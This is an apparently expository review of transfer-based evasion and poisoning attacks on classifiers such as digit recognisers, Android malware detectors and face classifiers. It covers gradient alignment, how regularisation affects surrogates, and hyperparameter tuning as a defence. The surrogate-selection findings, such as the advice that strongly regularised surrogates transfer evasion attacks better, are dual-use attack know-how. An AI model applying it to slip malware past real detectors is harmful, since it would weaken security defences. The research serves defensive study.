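Suppose an attacker changes an email by a small δ. The target's loss then rises by about δ·g, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, their best move is a step of length ε along ĝ, which raises the target's loss by about

ε‖g‖ × (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

Demontis and colleagues call ‖g‖ the size of the input gradient, S. When a different norm limits the attack, S is measured in the dual of that norm. The fraction is the gradient alignment, R, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack has R = 1, so R is the share of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer.

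For linear classifiers, the gradients always lie along the weight vectors, so a transferred ℓ2 attack of radius ε lowers the target's margin exactly as much as a direct attack of radius εR. If the target is the two-word spam filter with weights (3, −4) and the surrogate has a weight only on "prize", the alignment R is 3/5 = 0.6. The example email lies 0.6 from the target's boundary, so the transferred attack has to move it by 0.6/0.6 = 1, which means removing one "prize".

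The third measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss, V, which is the variance of the loss at the attack point across surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. If V is high, the attack may exploit a chance feature of the surrogate's training set that the target does not share.

S and V both depend on the scale of the weights, which does not affect the boundary. The evasion attack in these experiments maximises the negative margin, so for a linear classifier under ℓ2 attack S is the length of w. Demontis and colleagues compare S and V only between models trained with the same algorithm, but λ changes the scale within one algorithm too. R and the error under attack do not depend on scale, so whether a penalty helped has to be judged by the measured error.

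### Evading digit classifiers

The main evasion test used handwritten 8s and 9s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They attacked 1,000 test images and averaged the results over ten splits. In the table, the direct attack has an ℓ2 radius of 1 and the transferred attack a radius of 2. The transferred error is averaged over twelve targets: the ten models in the table and two random forests.

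| Model | Weak and strong setting | Error under direct attack, weak and strong target | Error under transferred attack, weak and strong surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | C = 100, 0.01 | 96%, 19% | 22%, 69% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10, 1 | 89%, 60% | 31%, 51% |
| Ridge classifier | penalty 1, 10 | 100%, 83% | 21%, 43% |
| Gaussian-kernel machine | C = 100, 1 | 17%, 10% | 57%, 68% |
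| Neural network, two hidden layers | weight decay 0, 0.01 | 31%, 21% | 56%, 66% |

In every pair, the weakly regularised target was easier to attack directly, and the strongly regularised surrogate produced attacks that transferred better. Every model had a clean error of 1% to 3%, so the strong penalties barely reduced accuracy. The sizes of the gaps are not comparable between rows because the two linear support vector machines have λ values a factor of 10,000 apart (about 0.0000017 and 0.017), while the logistic and ridge pairs differ only by a factor of ten.

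For the linear models, lower error under direct attack is good evidence that the boundary lies further away, because following the gradient is the best possible ℓ2 attack if limits on pixel values are ignored. Against the kernel machines and neural networks, a gradient search can fail and make a model look safer than it is. There was no sign of this here, as no transferred attack at either radius did more damage than the direct one. For the Gaussian-kernel pair, Demontis and colleagues report gradient sizes of 0.16 and 0.08, and the model with the larger gradients also had the higher error (17% against 10%). The weakly regularised logistic model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

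### Why strongly regularised surrogates work better

Two weakly regularised support vector machines trained on different digits had an alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. An attacker who copies the target's algorithm and its C of 100 therefore does badly. At a radius of 2, the transferred attack caused an error of 27% on the weakly regularised target, compared with 100% for a direct attack. The strongly regularised surrogate had an alignment of 0.32 with the same target, and its attack caused an error of 80%.

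These results fit well with the rule that a transferred attack of radius ε and alignment R works like a direct attack of radius εR. An alignment of 0.32 at radius 2 gives an effective radius of 0.64, and an alignment of 0.14 at radius 5 gives 0.70. The errors on the weakly regularised machine were also close, at 80% and 83%.

The alignments also suggest that the weight vectors of the weakly regularised machines are mostly noise from their own training sets. Suppose every weight vector is a shared direction plus such noise, and that the noise vectors are at right angles to one another and to the shared direction. The cosine with the shared direction is then √0.14 ≈ 0.37 for a weakly regularised machine and √0.88 ≈ 0.94 for a strongly regularised one, so the alignment between the two should be 0.37 × 0.94 ≈ 0.35. The measured values were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which machine was the surrogate.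 The logistic and ridge pairs fit the same calculation.

On these digits, a weak penalty therefore seems to have added mostly noise, tilting the boundary as overfitting does. The noise brings the boundary closer to the inputs, which makes the target easier to attack, and points the surrogate's attack in a direction other models do not share. If the weak penalty had instead added a fragile but useful feature, that feature would have appeared in every training set and kept the alignment between weakly regularised machines high.

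The attacker does not need much data. With only a fifth of the surrogate training data, attacks built on the strongly regularised support vector machine caused an average error of 64% at radius 2, compared with 69% with all of it. Attacks built on the weakly regularised one became more effective, raising the error from 22% to 41%. One likely reason is that keeping C fixed with a fifth of the data makes λ five times as large. This can't fully explain the improvement, because λ changed by the same factor for the weakly regularised ridge surrogate, whose attacks became slightly less effective.

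The random forests got about half the digits wrong even at radius 1, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues found that one tree split the digits by whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, so an invisible change to that pixel could move a digit to the other side of the split.

### Evading malware detectors

The second evasion test used Drebin, a collection of Android apps. The classifiers were trained on 30,000 apps, using 5,000 features that record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other elements. The attacker could only add features, up to 30 per app. With five added features, direct attacks got 98% of malware past the weakly regularised support vector machine and 27% past the strongly regularised one. The corresponding figures were 99% and 34% for the ridge classifiers, and 84% and 57% for logistic regression.

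Strongly regularised surrogates again did better on average, but not against every target. With ten added features, the strongly regularised support vector machine got 34% of malware past the average target, compared with 24% for the weakly regularised one. Against a weakly regularised support vector machine, the weakly regularised surrogate did better, getting 83% of malware past the target compared with 65% for the strongly regularised one.

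The noise calculation overestimates the alignment between the two kinds of machine here, which fits this exception. From the alignments within each kind, 0.22 and 0.64, it predicts about 0.38 between them, but the measured values were 0.13 and 0.17. The weakly regularised machines therefore seem to share features that the strongly regularised ones hardly use and that only a matching surrogate can exploit. The comparison is rougher than for the digits, since the cosine is only an approximate guide when the attacker changes a few features by a fixed amount.

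### Poisoning

The same three measures apply to poisoning if the loss is the error on clean validation data and the gradient is taken with respect to a planted point, allowing for retraining. Demontis and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on 500 handwritten 8s and 9s, planting at most 125 images, or 20% of the enlarged training set. They recomputed the attack for each model. The strongly regularised logistic and ridge models had a stronger penalty than in the evasion test, with C = 0.01 for logistic regression and a penalty of 100 for ridge. The weakly regularised ridge model had a penalty of 10.

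The table gives test errors. Clean errors were between 3% and 5%. The last column shows the highest error from any attack, direct or transferred, at 20% poison.

| Model | Direct, 5% poison, weak and strong | Direct, 20% poison, weak and strong | Worst of all attacks, 20% poison, weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 30%, 6% | 34%, 9% | 41%, 26% |
| Logistic regression | 24%, 9% | 31%, 28% | 37%, 28% |
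| Ridge classifier | 15%, 12% | 32%, 32% | 34%, 32% |
| Gaussian-kernel machine | 21%, 5% | 37%, 14% | 42%, 14% |

At 5% poison, a strong penalty helped in every pair. At 20%, it made no difference to the ridge classifier's error under direct attack, and it helped the linear support vector machine (SVM) less than the direct attack suggests. The direct attack raised the strongly regularised SVM's error to only 9%, but poisoned images prepared on a strongly regularised logistic surrogate raised it to 26%. An attacker who knew the SVM could have used those images too, so the direct search had missed a much better attack. Demontis and colleagues attribute such cases to smoother surrogates, on which a gradient search can find better optima. The hinge loss may also contribute, because its slope is constant or zero and so gives the search less information than the slope of the logistic loss.

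In a similar test on photographs of faces, classifiers trained on 300 images had errors of 13% to 17% without poison. At 5% poison, direct attacks raised the error of the linear support vector machine to 27% with a weak penalty and 19% with a strong one. For logistic regression, the errors were 37% and 31%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues recommend a surrogate regularised about as strongly as the target. This holds for the Gaussian-kernel machine with C = 100, whose error rose to 42% with a matching surrogate but stayed at 4% with the strongly regularised logistic one. The linear machine with C = 100 is an exception. The strongly regularised ridge surrogate worked best against it, raising its error to 41%, compared with 29% for the matching surrogate. They mention this exception for logistic and ridge surrogates.

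Alignment also predicts the success of transferred attacks much less well for poisoning than for evasion. The correlation between R and the ratio of transferred to direct error was 0.91 for evading digit classifiers and 0.69 for evading malware detectors, but only 0.31 for poisoning, with both digits and faces. The formula for R assumes a small step, but a planted image may have to change a lot to do any damage, especially against a strongly regularised model.

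### Later evidence on surrogates

In larger neural networks, more regularisation does not always make a better surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with a small radius improved surrogates, but a large radius made them worse. As the radius grew, the networks kept getting smoother (the gradient of the loss changed more slowly as the input changed), but their alignment with ordinary targets fell.

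They also compared a penalty on the input gradient with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The gradient penalty produced smoother networks, but sharpness-aware minimisation gave better surrogates in 11 of 12 untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 and worse ones in 11 of 12 on Imagenette. At the smallest attack radius, the success of transferred attacks correlated more strongly with alignment (0.75 to 0.92) than with smoothness (0.41 to 0.61). This agrees with the linear case, where the surrogate matters only through R.

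Evidence on adversarially trained surrogates is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made with these surrogates transferred better than attacks made with ordinary networks on ImageNet photographs, and warned that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no relation between a defended surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. However, it compared only about ten models, one from each tenth of a ranking. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

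### Tuning a network against two attackers

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied four training settings of target neural networks: the learning rate, weight decay, momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and batch size (the number of examples per step). They tested two attackers. One transferred attacks from ten surrogates. The other had no surrogate but could query the target 500 times. It tried random square-shaped changes and used the target's output scores to decide which to keep. Both attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

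Their theory starts from earlier findings that higher learning rates, more weight decay and smaller batches lead training to flatter minima, where the loss changes slowly with the weights. They argue that such networks also have lower curvature with respect to the input. For the querying attacker, they use a known lower bound on the size of the change needed to raise the loss by c:

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

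Here σ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the bound is 0.375 at σ = 0.5 and 0.125 at σ = 1.5, so the guaranteed distance is larger for a smoother network.

For transferred attacks, they argue the opposite, that a less smooth target is safer. Their proof gives an upper limit on the probability of transfer, with a term for each model of the form

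risk / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + R)/2)) − σε²)

where L is the lowest loss for a wrong label and B bounds the gradient. The formula does not support their proposition as they state it. A larger σ makes the denominator smaller and so raises the limit. Only a lower alignment can reduce it, and the effect is small, since lowering R from 0.25 to 0 reduces the factor after B only from 1.79 to 1.71.

The linear analysis gives a better explanation. A transferred attack has an effective radius of about εR, so it fails if R is close to zero. Zimmer and Karame measured a median alignment of about 0.25 between a surrogate and a target that both used the default learning rate, and it approached zero as they lowered the target's learning rate. Less regularisation brings the boundary closer but can also reduce R. The drop in alignment had the larger effect in Zimmer and Karame's networks, but the closer boundary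 had the larger effect on the digits, where attacks from the strongly regularised support vector machine at radius 2 fooled the weakly regularised one 80% of the time and another strongly regularised one 70%.

The table shows their results for a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The defaults are a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128, and every other row changes one setting. The weight decay corresponds to λ in the averaged form.

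| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 95% | 0% | 26% to 34% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.00008 | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| Weight decay 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
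| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

The learning rate had its largest effects on ensembles of three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data. Lowering the rate from 0.4 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 2% to 66%, a gain of 64 percentage points, which Zimmer and Karame report as "up to 64%". It also lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 83%. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved accuracy under query attack from 20% to 48%, a gain of 28 points. Both gains are between extreme settings. Lowering the rate from the default to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack by 59 points. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, had already found that splitting training between dissimilar networks protects against transferred attacks.

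The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 11% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

The weight decay results are less regular than the theory predicts. Very low values protected the single network against transferred attacks, but accuracy went from 16% to 27%, 41% and then 18% as weight decay doubled three times, from 0.000001 to 0.000008. Against the query attack, the single network did best at moderate values and worst at the highest ones. Zimmer and Karame conclude that more weight decay helps against queries, but for the ensembles trained on separate data this holds only up to a point. With three networks on evenly divided data, accuracy under query attack rose from 35% at the lowest weight decay to 46% at the default, then fell to 32% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues also found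 that the link between smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the input was weak and unstable, although they tested other regularisers.

To find a setting that works against both attackers, Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations for high accuracy on clean images and under whichever of the two attacks reduced it more. The best single network reached 87% on clean images, 51% under transferred attack and 30% under query attack. The gain against transferred attacks is large, but the query result is within the 26% to 34% range that the default settings produced in different experiments. An ensemble of seven networks did better overall, with 90%, 47% and 46% respectively. The recommended weight decay ranged from 0.0000026 to 0.005 depending on how the networks divided the data, so the search did not produce a single best penalty.

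All the surrogates used default settings, so part of the protection may come from the target being unlike them. An attacker who expected a low learning rate or little weight decay could train surrogates the same way. On the digits, matching surrogates were still poorly aligned with their targets, but on the malware data matching helped the attacker.

Adversarial training was much stronger against both attackers. For a single network, accuracy was about 86% on clean data, 69% under transferred attack and 68% under query attack. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, whereas the tuned networks needed fewer passes over the data than the default ones, not counting the search for their settings.
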